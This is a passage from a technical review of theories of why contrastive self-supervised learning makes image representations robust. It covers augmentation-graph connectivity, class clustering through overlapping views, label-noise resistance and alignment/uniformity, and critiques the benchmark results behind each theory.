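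The loss determines the representation only up to a rotation, so class and domain need not be encoded in separate neurons. After a rotation by 45 degrees, one neuron would give about 0.78 for the clock sketch and 0.07 for the clock photo, and the other would give the reverse. Each neuron looks very sensitive to domain, yet their sum is the same for both images, and a linear classifier can use it. Madan and colleagues score each neuron separately, so their scores would not detect that the sum is unchanged.

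The example also shows how much the two accounts share. The class coordinate is 0.6 for a clock in either domain, so the direction the classifier uses is perfectly invariant. Shen and colleagues' argument counts against the claim that the whole representation must be invariant, but not against the weaker claim that the classifier needs some invariant direction.

### How the class direction gets lost

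If augmentation still leaves both class and domain unchanged with probability 0.6, but changes only the domain with probability 0.05, only the class with 0.2 and both with 0.15, a clock photo is more likely to become a butterfly sketch than a clock sketch. Positive pairs then agree on domain in 68% of cases, on the mixed feature in 62.5% and on class in only 54.5%. The eigenvalues become 0.36 for domain, 0.25 for the mixed feature and 0.09 for class, so an encoder with three outputs discards class.

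The sketches are still easy to separate, because the mixed feature is positive for the clock sketch and negative for the butterfly sketch. Its sign is reversed on photos, so a classifier with perfect accuracy on sketches gets both photos wrong. This is much like the counterexample of Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, except that the two domains remain easy to tell apart here.

A larger encoder would not help. Even with all four outputs, a classifier built from the difference between the two sketches combines the class and mixed features, and the mixed feature outweighs the class feature on photos. Accuracy on photos depends on whether a photo has stronger links to sketches of its own class than to sketches of the other class.

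### From four images to many classes

The general theorem replaces the four images with $r$ classes in two domains and $n$ inputs for each combination. Edges follow a stochastic block model, in which two inputs are linked with probability $\rho$ if they share class and domain, $\alpha$ if they share only class, $\beta$ if only domain and $\gamma$ if neither. The theorem requires $\rho$ to exceed both $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and both of those to exceed $\gamma$, so augmentation must be most likely to link images that share both class and domain and least likely to link images that share neither.

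A linear classifier trained on the source has low error on the target with probability at least 0.999 if the encoder has $r+1$ outputs, $n$ is large enough and the penalty on the classifier's weights is suitably small. The bound on the error shrinks as $n$ grows and as $\alpha$ and $\beta$ rise further above $\gamma$. A companion result shows that some linear classifier can also identify the domain with low error.

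The $r+1$ outputs leave room for the constant, $r-1$ class features and one domain feature, but with many classes the encoder would usually be sensitive to domain even with fewer outputs. The eigenvalues in the proof imply that the domain feature ranks above the class features whenever $r(\beta-\gamma) > 2(\alpha-\gamma)$. The number of classes matters because the links between all the classes within a domain raise the eigenvalue of the single domain feature. With 40 classes, an encoder would learn class before domain only if $\alpha-\gamma$ were at least 20 times as large as $\beta-\gamma$.

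Shen and colleagues also construct a case with eight inputs in which contrastive pre-training makes no errors on the target, while ordinary training and DANN can each misclassify a third of the target inputs. DANN trains the encoder so that a domain classifier fails on its output. Here, some target inputs lie two augmentation steps from any labelled source input. Neither ordinary training nor DANN constrains the labels of those inputs, but contrastive pre-training links them to the source through other target inputs. The proof shows that solutions with these errors can be optimal under the two methods' objectives, but not that training would find them.

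### Accuracy on four benchmarks

For the main experiments, Shen and colleagues used DomainNet (40 classes as photographs, sketches, paintings and clip art) and Living-17 and Entity-30, two collections built from ImageNet in which the domains are different subtypes of a class. The class "ape", for example, contains gibbons, orangutans, gorillas and chimpanzees, some of which are in the source and the rest in the target. The fourth benchmark transfers from STL-10 to CIFAR-10, two sets of small photographs.

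The table compares the target accuracy of contrastive pre-training with that of DANN and SENTRY, which trains on its own predictions for target images and checks whether these agree across augmentations. For every method except pre-training, the table gives the better result from two augmentation schemes.

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | DANN | SENTRY | Contrastive pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
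| DomainNet, average of 12 pairs | 37.7% | 45.8% | 31.6% | 44.9% |
| Living-17 | 63.3% | 71.3% | 75.5% | 75.1% |
| Entity-30 | 52.7% | 57.5% | 58.9% | 62.0% |
| STL-10 to CIFAR-10 | 57.4% | 55.2% | 53.8% | 75.4% |

Pre-training is competitive even though the rival methods' settings were chosen by accuracy on the target test set, which should have favoured them. However, the table uses each rival's final network. When Shen and colleagues instead stopped SENTRY at its best source accuracy, which needs no target labels, it reached 79.2% on Living-17 and 63.5% on Entity-30, beating pre-training on both. Pre-training's largest lead, on CIFAR-10, comes from a SimCLR encoder pre-trained on CIFAR images, which are the target domain, so it is weak evidence about links between source and target.

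The other three rows use SwAV pre-training, which assigns each augmented view of an image to a learned cluster and trains the network to predict that cluster from another view. SwAV has no explicit negative pairs, so its loss is quite different from the spectral loss in the theory. MoCo-V3, a later version of MoCo, did about as well as SwAV on Living-17 (74.9%) and Entity-30 (63.0%), which suggests that the result does not depend on SwAV's clusters. On DomainNet, MoCo-V3 reached 41.6%, but the older MoCo-V2 reached only 32.9%, less than DANN with either set of augmentations. Shen and colleagues did not tune either version of MoCo for these datasets.

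### How much of the domain remains

To measure invariance, Shen and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier to tell apart two domains of one class, such as clock photos and clock sketches. A high error means the domains are hard to separate in the representation. If the two groups are equally large, guessing gives an error of 50%. They did the same for two classes within one domain.

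| | DomainNet: DANN | DomainNet: SwAV | Living-17: DANN | Living-17: SwAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in telling domains apart | 13.6% | 7.5% | 18.0% | 12.7% |
| Error in telling classes apart | 5.7% | 7.0% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Target accuracy | 45.0% | 44.9% | 68.1% | 75.1% |

The DANN figures come from shorter training runs than those in the previous table. On DomainNet, the domain is about as easy to predict from SwAV's representation as the class is, and the error in telling domains apart is little more than half of that for DANN. Their target accuracies are nearly equal. On Living-17, the representation from which the domain is easier to predict is also more accurate. Greater invariance of the whole representation therefore seems unlikely to explain why SwAV does well here.

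The comparison has limits. DANN's representation is not invariant either, since a linear classifier can identify the domain from it about 86% of the time on DomainNet. The errors for SwAV were measured on the pre-trained encoder, but the target accuracies were measured after fine-tuning the whole network on source labels. The table also compares contrastive pre-training with another method, not with a more invariant version of itself. *ArCL*, which pulls together the worst-aligned pairs, concludes the opposite, that contrastive training transfers better when it enforces more invariance.

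### Do the links predict accuracy?

Nobody can compute the augmentation graph of real photographs, so Shen and colleagues estimated its connectivities by training a network from scratch to tell augmented images of one class-domain combination from those of another. They took the network's test error as a measure of how much the two groups overlap. On DomainNet, the average error was 27.4% for pairs of groups that share only the class ($\alpha$), 32.9% for those that share only the domain ($\beta$) and 25.1% for those that share neither ($\gamma$). On Living-17, the corresponding errors were 36.6%, 21.4% and 19.6%.

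The averages are in the order the theorem requires, but on DomainNet the margin between $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ is narrow. For photographs and sketches, $\alpha$ is 21.5% and $\gamma$ is 20.5%. Each network also had few training images, which inflates its error. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model for the same task, the errors fell to 4.6%, 1.4% and 0.5%. This reversed the order of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, though $\gamma$ remained the smallest.

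They then fitted the formula $(\alpha/\gamma)^{w_1}(\beta/\gamma)^{w_2}$ to SwAV's target accuracy on the 12 DomainNet pairs, measured as the gain over the worst source for the same target. The fit had an $R^2$ of 0.78, with exponents of 14.9 and 2.7. The $R^2$ was 0.79 for MoCo-V2 and 0.60 for MoCo-V3, but averaged 0.21 for DANN and SENTRY. The ratios therefore work for contrastive methods and mostly fail for the others. This is more specific evidence than better transfer between similar domains, which any theory would predict. However, SENTRY's accuracy fell to 2% on some pairs, which no smooth formula would capture.

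I would not put much weight on the 0.78 itself.

The formula has two free parameters and is fitted to 12 points. These points come from only six combinations of domains, so $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ take six values each. Four of the points are the worst sources themselves, whose gain is zero by construction. With an exponent of 14.9, a 1% error in the estimate of $\alpha/\gamma$ changes the prediction by about 16%.

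The pruning test is better evidence because it intervenes on the links. Shen and colleagues trained a classifier to tell source from target images in four Living-17 classes, then pre-trained encoders on subsets of the data. One kind of subset contained the images whose domain was most obvious, which should do least to bridge the two domains. At all five subset sizes, pre-training on these images gave target accuracy 4 to 16 points lower than pre-training on equally many random images. It also did worse than pre-training on the images whose domain was least obvious, so selection as such did not cause the drop. But removing the bridging images may also have made the representation less invariant to domain. Without a measurement of that invariance, the result is also consistent with the invariance account.

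### Are the directions really separate?

Shen and colleagues also compared the weights of linear classifiers trained on SwAV's representation. If class and domain occupy separate directions, a class classifier and a domain classifier should have nearly orthogonal weights, with a cosine similarity near 0. Class classifiers trained separately on source and target should have similar weights, with a cosine similarity near 1.

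The average cosine between the weights of the class and domain classifiers was between 0.013 and 0.018. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.018. The result therefore rules out a strong overlap between class and domain, but unrelated weights would produce a similar value.

The cosine between the source and target classifiers was 0.40 on Living-17 and 0.19 on DomainNet, far above the level of random directions but far below the 1 of the four-image example. After fine-tuning, the DomainNet cosine rose to 0.26. The class directions in the two domains are therefore related but not the same, which fits a target accuracy of 45% better than the idealised picture does.

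### A weaker condition for transfer

The stochastic block model gives every pair of inputs with the same relation the same chance of an edge, so every photograph of a dog is equally close to every sketch of a dog. Shen and colleagues concede that this may be unrealistic. Several of the same researchers removed the assumption in a follow-up, *Beyond Separability* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2022). They call a representation linearly transferable if a linear classifier trained on the source also predicts the classes of the target. This is stricter than linear separability, which requires only that some linear classifier can tell the groups apart.

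The main condition is that every target image has much stronger links to its own class in the source than to any other class there (a factor of eight is enough). These links must also not be too weak compared with the overall leakage between clusters. Links between different classes within one domain, the $\beta$ of the earlier theorem, no longer have a required minimum strength.

Dropping that comparison helps to explain a symmetry in Shen and colleagues' experiments. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photos also works on sketches, and one trained to tell photos of dogs from sketches of dogs also works on cats. The condition in *Beyond Separability* allows both transfers, whereas an explanation that requires photos of dogs to be closer to sketches of dogs than to photos of cats accounts for the first but rules out the second.

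The proof follows a random walk that starts at a target image and moves along the edges of the graph. If the image has stronger links to its own class in the source than to other classes, the walk is more likely to reach that class. This reasoning led to a new classifier, which averages the source representations of each class and multiplies the averages by the covariance matrix of all the representations. The multiplication gives more weight to directions in which the representations vary most.

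The four images illustrate why this helps. If the encoder has all four outputs, we can check whether the clock photo is closer to the clock sketch or the butterfly sketch. The class feature contributes 0.36 in favour of the clock sketch, and the mixed feature contributes 0.09 against it. Multiplying by the covariance squares these contributions to 0.130 and 0.008, so the misleading one shrinks from a quarter of the helpful one to a sixteenth. In the failing case, the same multiplication would make the comparison worse.

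HaoChen and colleagues tested this on encoders trained with the spectral loss, with these target accuracies:

| Classifier | Living-17 | Entity-30 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | 54.7% | 46.4% |
| Class averages | 67.4% | 62.3% |
| Class averages with covariance | 72.0% | 65.1% |

Within each column, the encoder and its invariance are the same, but target accuracy differs by 17 to 19 points. Plain class averages were less accurate than the linear probe on the source but much more accurate on the target. Apparently the representation contains class directions that carry over to the target, but a probe fitted closely to source labels uses them poorly. This is the clearest evidence in either paper that transfer depends on which directions the classifier uses as well as on what the encoder has removed.

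HaoChen and colleagues kept the projection head and used its output because this improved accuracy considerably. In SimCLR, that output is more invariant than the head's input, so this detail fits the invariance account better.

### Without images of the target

All of these results rely on unlabelled target images during pre-training. No such images are available for training in domain generalisation or in Mason and colleagues' tests on combined corruptions, so the theory has no target nodes to link to the source.

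An appendix to *Connect, Not Collapse* shows what happens to SwAV in that case:

| Images used in pre-training | Living-17 | Entity-30 |
|---|---|---|
| Source only | 62.7% | 52.3% |
| Target only | 70.4% | 60.3% |
| Source and target | 75.1% | 62.0% |
| Larger set that includes both | 82.0% | 65.9% |

With source images only, SwAV did no better than the best ordinary training (63.3% and 52.7%). So on these benchmarks, contrastive pre-training had no advantage unless it included target images.

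Pre-training on the target alone produced most of the gain, which the theory does not easily explain. Without source images, the loss has no links between source and target to use, yet accuracy rose by about 8 points on each benchmark. Adding the source images raised it by another 4.7 and 1.7 points. Much of the benefit may come from learning good features for the kinds of object in the target, and a smaller part from the links between domains.

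Results from larger pre-training sets offer some support for the explanation based on links. On DomainNet, pre-training on additional domains raised average accuracy from 44.9% to 51.7%, but the gains were very uneven. Transfer from clip art to paintings improved from 25.1% to 41.7%, while transfer from photographs to sketches gained less than a percentage point. Photographs have relatively strong links to paintings, so they could connect clip art to paintings. More data could also have helped the weakest pairs most for other reasons. Non-contrastive losses, which use no negatives, did just as well with this kind of pre-training. Barlow Twins, for example, reached 85.1% on Living-17 after pre-training on ImageNet.

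Domain generalisation also weakens the argument that a classifier will ignore the domain. The domain feature is constant in the labelled data when there is one source domain, but it can predict the label when there are several. If most sketches in the training set show clocks and most photographs show butterflies, using the domain feature helps a classifier fit the training labels, so a representation without that feature would be safer. This may be part of why removing domain information helped in Lewis and colleagues' experiment when the classifier had all the labels.

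### Later work

*Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) combined contrastive pre-training with self-training, in which a classifier learns from its own predictions on unlabelled target images. Across eight datasets with a distribution shift, the combination was 3 to 8% more accurate than either method alone. Without a shift, the benefits were not additive. One would expect these results if pre-training only partly aligns the class directions of source and target, and self-training then corrects the classifier.

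*Connect Later* (2024) examines cases where standard augmentations link the wrong groups. The representation then separates the classes within each domain, but a source-trained classifier transfers poorly, as in the failing four-image case. Fine-tuning on source images with augmentations designed for the particular shift still works in these cases, so good links during pre-training can help transfer but are not necessary.

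Other papers use connectivity more as a tool than as a hypothesis to test. *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (2025) reuses the ratios $\alpha/\gamma$ and $\beta/\gamma$ to analyse new augmentations. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) applies the idea to domain generalisation. Its measure of connectivity is based on distances between representations of the same class, and lower values mean better connected. On PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the measure was 0.54 for a pre-trained model and 1.37 for ordinary training. But short distances between domains are more like invariance than like Shen and colleagues' proposal, in which the domains may lie far apart.

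The most direct recent support for separate directions comes from Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. They prove that, under standard training and three formal requirements for generalising to unseen combinations, a representation must be a sum of components, one for each concept, with the components of different concepts orthogonal. If the concepts are class and domain, this is the arrangement in the four-image example. They found that CLIP, the related image–text model SigLIP and the image model DINO have this structure only in part, and that models with more of it generalise better to unseen combinations. DINO trains without negative pairs, so the structure does not seem to require a contrastive loss.

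## Clustering inputs of the same class

The argument from separate directions assumes that pre-training produces class directions, which would be an odd result for a loss that uses no labels. SimCLR even pushes each image of a car away from the other car images in its batch. But after training, images of the same class tend to lie near each other in the representation. This grouping could explain robustness without any special insensitivity to blur or fog, because a corrupted image of a car may move some way and still lie closer to other cars than to pens.

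Invariance to the augmentations does not guarantee that inputs of the same class cluster together. *Chaos Is a Ladder* (Yifei Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves this by constructing a bad encoder. Suppose the augmentations are so weak that no two photographs can produce the same view. An encoder can then be perfectly invariant, giving all views of one photograph the same vector, while scattering the photographs at random, evenly over the sphere. This minimizes InfoNCE, because positive pairs coincide and negatives are as spread out as they can be. But every region of the sphere contains all the classes in equal proportions, so with ten classes a classifier is right about 10% of the time. The loss alone does not rule out this solution, though a real network may well avoid it for other reasons.

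### From one wheel to a whole class

Wang and colleagues argue that contrastive training clusters inputs of the same class because it uses very strong augmentations. A crop that keeps 8% of a photograph of a car may show little except a wheel, and wheels look alike. Suppose photographs of a red Thunderbird and a white Lancer can both yield the same picture of a wheel. The loss pulls each car's vector towards the wheel's vector, so the two cars end up close together even though no positive pair contained both.

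The effect also extends to images that are only indirectly linked. A third car that shares a headlight with the Lancer but nothing with the Thunderbird joins the same group. To make this precise, they use a simpler augmentation graph than HaoChen and colleagues did. Its nodes are the original training photographs, and two photographs are linked if some augmentation of one equals some augmentation of the other. If a chain of links connects every two photographs of a class, and the two members of each positive pair have exactly the same vector, then the whole class shares one vector.

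In this explanation, invariance produces clustering. The loss only requires an image of a car to keep the same vector when cropped, but crops of different cars overlap, so the images end up grouped by class. The two explanations are therefore not always rivals. Where views overlap, more invariance to cropping should also make classes tighter, and an experiment that increases both can't be used to determine which one improved robustness.

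Overlap can also group inputs of different classes. If a crop of a car's wheel matches a crop of a lorry's wheel, the same process pulls lorries in among the cars. The theorem therefore needs an assumption about how often such matches occur.

### What the bound assumes

Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues (2019) proved an earlier guarantee using a latent-class model. They treated the two members of a positive pair as independent draws from one hidden class, like photos of two different cars. The average similarity of positive pairs then equals the average similarity between an image and the mean of its class, so contrastive training is almost equivalent to training with labels. But two crops of one photo of a car share the paint, background and lighting, so they are not independent draws. Wang and colleagues object that if the assumption held, the pairs would be about as informative as labels,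 leaving little to explain.

Dropping the assumption adds a term to the guarantee, the variance of the representations within each class. In the scattered encoder this variance is as large as it can be. Overlap is what keeps it small. The fullest version of the result is in Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*. They assume that at most a share $\alpha$ of positive pairs mix two classes, that chains of links connect each class, and that no positive pair lies more than $\varepsilon$ apart. It follows that

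$$L_{\text{class}} \;\le\; L_{\text{contrastive}} + 2D\varepsilon + 4\sqrt{\alpha} + \frac{e}{\sqrt{M}},$$

where $M$ is the number of negatives and $e$ is about 2.718. $L_{\text{class}}$ is the classification loss of a simple classifier that compares an image with the average of each class. $D$ is the graph's diameter, the number of links between the two photographs of one class that are hardest to connect. A similar inequality bounds the classification loss from below.

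The diameter matters because small errors add up along a chain. Each link in the graph has two steps, from one car to the shared wheel and from the wheel to the other car. If each step covers a distance of at most 0.05, photographs three links apart can differ by as much as 0.3. A class whose members overlap directly should therefore form a tighter cluster than one held together by long chains, even if the positive pairs are equally well aligned. In simulations, Wang and colleagues found that the diameter was infinite when weak augmentation left a class in disconnected pieces, and fell to 1 when every two images shared a view.

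The last term is relevant to a puzzle about SimCLR, whose negatives include images of the anchor's own class. Zhang and colleagues treat the negatives as a random sample for estimating how similar the anchor is to the class averages. With $M$ negatives, the error is at most $e/\sqrt{M}$, so more negatives help. Negatives from the anchor's own class belong in the sample because an ordinary classifier's softmax also includes the correct class in its denominator.

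The bound is a weak predictor of accuracy and is more useful as a list of factors that should affect it. With a diameter of 3, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, 1% of pairs that mix classes, and the 8,190 negatives of SimCLR's default batch, the three extra terms are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.03, or 0.73 in total. On this loss, an encoder that gives every image the same vector scores 0 and a perfect ten-class encoder scores about −0.93. So even under favourable conditions, the theorem allows a mediocre classifier.

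### Looking for overlap in photographs

Exact overlap is too rare in a real training set to give the graph many links, so Wang and colleagues looked for approximate overlap instead. They augmented each of a sample of CIFAR-10 test images 20 times and linked two images if their closest versions had nearly the same representation. Then they varied the size of the crops:

| Share of the image in each crop | Links between images | Accuracy |
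|---|---|---|
| 99–100% | Few, all within a class | 25% |
| 8–100% | 96.4% within a class | 75% |
| 1–3% | 12.4% within a class | 29% |

With ten equal classes, about 10% of links drawn at random would fall within a class, so the smallest crops connect images almost regardless of class. The theory predicts this pattern, but so does the view that an encoder can have too little or too much invariance, since a crop of 2% leaves hardly anything to recognise. The links also depend on distances in a trained network's representation, which may already group images by class, so the 96.4% is probably too high. In the top row, accuracy was well above the 10% expected from guessing even though there was almost no overlap, so some information about class must have come from something other than overlap.

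They also built a measure of overlap that needs no labels. It starts from a confusion ratio, the share of augmented views whose nearest neighbour in the representation comes from a different photograph. Strong augmentation makes this ratio high before training, and successful training brings it down. The measure, called average relative confusion (ARC), is

$$\text{ARC} = \frac{1 - \text{confusion after training}}{1 - \text{confusion before training}}.$$

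If confusion falls from 60% to 5%, ARC is 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. With weak augmentation, confusion might start at 2% and fall to zero, giving an ARC of only 1.02. Across SimCLR models trained on CIFAR-10 with random combinations of cropping and colour changes, the logarithm of ARC correlated with accuracy at 0.80. Zhang and colleagues later found that a few extreme views distort the measure, and tried variants less sensitive to outliers. Their generalised measure reached a correlation of 0.954, against 0.905 for a rival method that tests how well the representation predicts an image's rotation. The contrastive loss was a poor guide to accuracy, staying between 4.8 and 5.0 for most models while accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%.

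So ARC is useful for choosing augmentations, but I doubt it supports the clustering account in particular. One minus the confusion ratio is the share of views whose nearest neighbour comes from the same photograph. This is almost exactly the invariance score from the MNIST experiments with a consistency loss. ARC is therefore the invariance score after training divided by the score before, and its success could equally support the invariance account.

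The falling confusion ratio is also hard to reconcile with the theorem's ideal case. If all cars shared one vector, a view's nearest neighbour would usually come from another car, and the ratio would be close to 100%. In the successful runs it fell towards zero. The trained encoder evidently puts the views of each car in a tight group, separate from other cars' groups but in roughly the same neighbourhood.

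### Which part of the loss forms the classes

In *Reverse Engineering Self-Supervised Learning*, Ben-Shaul, Galanti and colleagues (2023) studied how these groups develop during training and came to a conclusion that seems to contradict the overlap theory. They trained networks on CIFAR-100 with VICReg, a non-contrastive loss, which means it uses no negative pairs. Its invariance term measures the squared distance between the representations of two augmented views of an image. Its regularisation term prevents collapse by keeping each entry of the representation varied and the entries uncorrelated.

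The experiment tracked clustering with a nearest-centre classifier, which assigns an input to the group whose average is closest. In one test, each group was the augmented versions of a single photograph; in another, each was one of CIFAR-100's 100 classes. By the end of training, the classifier's accuracy on training images was nearly perfect for photographs and about 41% for classes. Clustering by photograph improved early and then levelled off, while clustering by class kept improving through most of the 1,000 passes over the data.

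The invariance term of the loss hardly improved during training, while the regularisation term kept falling and a linear probe's accuracy kept rising. Ben-Shaul and colleagues conclude that regularisation drives the grouping by class. To test this, they changed the weight of the variance part of the regularisation from its default of 25. Lowering it to 5 made accuracy much lower, while raising it to 100 left accuracy about the same, although the invariance term ended up considerably worse.

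The flat curve in that last run is evidence against the idea that accuracy simply follows alignment, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the invariance term measures absolute distance. Suppose two views of a car are 0.1 apart when a typical pair of photographs is 0.2 apart, and the views are still 0.1 apart after training has spread the photographs to a distance of 1. The invariance term has not changed, but the views are now five times closer relative to the typical distance between photographs.

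The overlap theory also suggests how regularisation could produce classes without class information. The regulariser spreads representations out, while the invariance term holds together images that share views. Representations of cars cannot move far from one another without increasing the invariance loss, but they can move away from those of pens. Most of the visible progress would then appear in the regularisation term, while the invariance term determines which images stay together. Ben-Shaul and colleagues did not test this, and they say it remains unclear how regularisation leads to semantic classes.

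One of their measurements counts against the simplest version of the theory. They compared real classes with arbitrary ones, taken from the predictions of an untrained network, and tracked the spread within classes and the distance between class averages. Relative to the arbitrary classes, the real ones moved further apart, but their internal spread stayed about the same. The overlap theorem relies on the variance within a class shrinking, whereas here the classes became easier to tell apart because their centres separated.

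It is uncertain how far these findings apply to losses with negatives. SimCLR appears only in an appendix, where its accuracy is slightly lower than VICReg's but develops similarly across layers and over training. The study showed the split between invariance and regularisation only for VICReg. The same comparison would be easy to make for InfoNCE, which divides into a term that pulls positives together and a term that pushes negatives away. The study also deliberately avoided distribution shift by testing on the dataset used for training, so it helps explain where classes come from but does not directly explain robustness.

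### Why clusters help with wrong labels

Label noise gives clustering its best claim to explain a kind of robustness, because the images do not change at all. Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise*, consider an encoder trained without labels and a linear classifier trained on top with partly wrong ones. (Yihao Xue also led the later work on projection heads.)

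If 100 photographs of sports cars all have the same representation, the classifier must make the same prediction for all of them, so it can do no better than average their labels. Suppose 80 of the labels are wrong and spread evenly over nine other classes. "Car" still has 20 labels, and each of the other classes has about nine. The classifier therefore predicts "car" for all 100 photographs, including the 80 with wrong labels. It cannot memorise an individual wrong label, because nothing in the representation distinguishes that photograph from the rest.

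The theorem extends this to representations that are only nearly identical. It assumes that each class consists of sub-classes, such as apples and oranges within fruit. It also uses the edge weights of HaoChen and colleagues' augmentation graph. A sub-class is compact if the weights from any one of its images to any two others differ by a factor of at most $1+\delta$. Sub-classes are distinguishable if the weight between images from different ones is at most $\xi$ times the weight between images from the same one. Both $\delta$ and $\xi$ should be small.

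If the representations of all training images are stacked as the rows of a matrix, its singular values measure how strongly the data vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Xue and colleagues prove that there is one large singular value per sub-class and that the rest sum to order $\sqrt{\delta}+\xi$. The matrix is therefore close to low rank, and its strong directions line up with the correct labels. To memorise a wrong label, the classifier would have to use the weak directions, which requires large weights, and a penalty on weight size discourages this.

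For random errors in the labels, the theorem gives a limit on how much noise the classifier can tolerate. If $\xi$ is zero, it recovers the correct label of every training image as long as the share of wrong labels, $q$, satisfies

$$q \;<\; \frac{1}{1 + c\,\dfrac{n_{\max}}{n_{\min}}} - O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\delta}}{\beta}\right).$$

Here $n_{\max}$ and $n_{\min}$ are the sizes of the largest and smallest sub-classes, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $c$ is the largest share of a sub-class's wrong labels that go to any single class. With ten classes, equal sub-classes, evenly spread errors and a negligible $\delta$, the limit is 90%. If the largest sub-class is twice the size of the smallest, the limit falls to 82%. If all the wrong labels in some sub-class are the same class, the limit is 50%, because beyond that point the wrong class outnumbers the correct one.

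The assumptions are very strong. Real augmentations pair two crops of one apple far more often than crops of two different apples, so edge weights within a sub-class are far from equal. If $\delta$ and $\xi$ are both zero, the two members of a positive pair are independent given their sub-class, as in the latent-class model but with sub-classes in place of classes. The theorem also covers only the exact minimum of the spectral loss and accuracy on the training images.

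The experiments pre-trained a small network, ResNet-32, with SimCLR and then fine-tuned all its layers on noisy labels. Two of the fine-tuning methods, Crust and ELR, are specific to noisy labels. Crust selects examples whose gradients cluster together, and ELR keeps the network's predictions close to its earlier ones. Mixup, a general-purpose method, trains on blends of two images and their labels. The table gives test accuracy without and with SimCLR pre-training when 20% or 80% of the labels are wrong at random.

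| Fine-tuning method | CIFAR-10, 20% wrong | CIFAR-10, 80% wrong | CIFAR-100, 20% wrong | CIFAR-100, 80% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crust | 85.3 → 86.5 | 33.8 → 77.9 | 62.9 → 63.0 | 18.5 → 34.8 |
| Mixup | 89.7 → 90.8 | 40.7 → 74.8 | 64.0 → 64.4 | 15.1 → 30.3 |
| ELR | 90.6 → 91.3 | 69.5 → 77.7 | 63.6 → 64.7 | 23.4 → 35.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning (with pre-training only) | 88.8 | 72.0 | 63.5 | 36.7 |

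At 20% noise, pre-training adds at most about one point. At 80%, it adds between 8 and 44 points, and ordinary fine-tuning of a pre-trained network beats all three other methods when those are used without pre-training. A generally better encoder would presumably help at both noise levels, so the much larger gain at 80% suggests a real effect on memorisation. Pre-training also helps with natural errors. On a 50-class subset of WebVision, a collection of images from web searches, it raised ELR's accuracy from 76.3% to 79.5% and Mixup's from 71.4% to 76.3%.

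Results on CIFAR-100 fall far short of the theory. With 100 equal classes and evenly spread errors, the formula would allow 99% noise, but accuracy at 80% noise was under 37%. Xue and colleagues explain that more classes usually mean more overlapping sub-classes, and that the damage from overlap grows quickly with their number. ResNet-34, which has 46 times as many parameters as ResNet-32, reached 69.4% with pre-training and Mixup, compared with 30.3% for the smaller network. Xue and colleagues attribute this to a lower contrastive loss, which brings the representation closer to the theoretical one, though a larger network might also do better for reasons unrelated to the contrastive loss.

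The theorem covers only a linear classifier, so it also does not apply to the experiments, which fine-tune every layer. To see whether the same mechanism operates there, the researchers examined the Jacobian, the matrix of how each output changes with each weight, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Pre-training greatly shrank the Jacobian's smaller singular values, which slows the memorisation of wrong labels, but it hardly improved the alignment between the Jacobian's main directions and the correct labels. Only the part of the mechanism that slows memorisation therefore seems to carry over to fine-tuning.

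The simplest alternative explanation is that the encoder benefits from never training on wrong labels during pre-training. This must explain part of the benefit, but it can't explain all of it. The scattered encoder from the start of this section never trains on wrong labels either, and it is perfectly invariant to its augmentations, yet with enough dimensions a linear classifier could use its scattered vectors to memorise every wrong label. A direct test would compare encoders that are all pre-trained without labels and equally invariant, but differ in how tightly they group the classes.

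### Clusters in a new domain

The overlap theorem does not cover new domains. Its graph contains only the training photographs, so a car in fog is connected to the other cars only if its views resemble theirs. In domain adaptation, unlabelled foggy images can supply the missing connections, much as in Shen and colleagues' theory. In domain generalisation, training can at most connect the domains it has, and *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* works towards this by measuring how close images of one class lie across those domains. Even if horses are connected across photographs, paintings and sketches, an X-ray of a horse may not be connected to them.

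HaoChen and colleagues found that a classifier based on class averages, the kind the overlap theorem uses, transferred much better under distribution shift than a linear probe on the same encoder. This fits the clustering account, because class averages work well when a class occupies one neighbourhood and its members differ mostly in ways that don't matter. However, the encoder had also been trained on target images.

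The clustering and invariance accounts also predict different patterns of success and failure. If the encoder is robust because it ignores blur, the gain should be largest for blur and similar changes. If it is robust because classes lie far apart, the gain should extend to changes that resemble none of the augmentations, as long as they move the representation by less than the gap between classes. ReLIC's results look more like the second pattern, since its largest gains over SimCLR were on pixelation and JPEG compression. On the clustering account, a car in fog is most likely to be mistaken for a lorry, because cars and lorries share wheels and lie close together, and the same mistake should be the most likely one under noise or odd lighting. On the invariance account, errors should depend more on the type of corruption than on which classes are neighbours. Comparing one encoder's errors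 across many corruptions would show which pattern holds, without new training.

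## Pushing inputs apart and keeping variety within a class

InfoNCE pushes photographs of different cars apart, even though they belong to the same class. According to another explanation of robustness, this repulsion helps because it keeps differences that a new task or an unusual input may depend on. If robustness came only from tight class clusters, the ideal loss would pull every image of a car to a single point.

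### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, gave each half of the loss its own measure. For an encoder $f$ whose vectors have length one, the usual versions are

$$L_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-f(x^+)\rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{uniform}} = \log \mathbb{E}\, e^{-2\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert^2},$$

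where $x$ and $x^+$ form a positive pair and $x$ and $x'$ are independent random inputs. Lower is better for both. The alignment loss is zero when positive pairs coincide. The uniformity loss depends mostly on pairs that lie close together. A collapsed encoder scores 0, because every distance is zero. Vectors spread evenly in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so their squared distances are close to 2 and the loss is close to −4.

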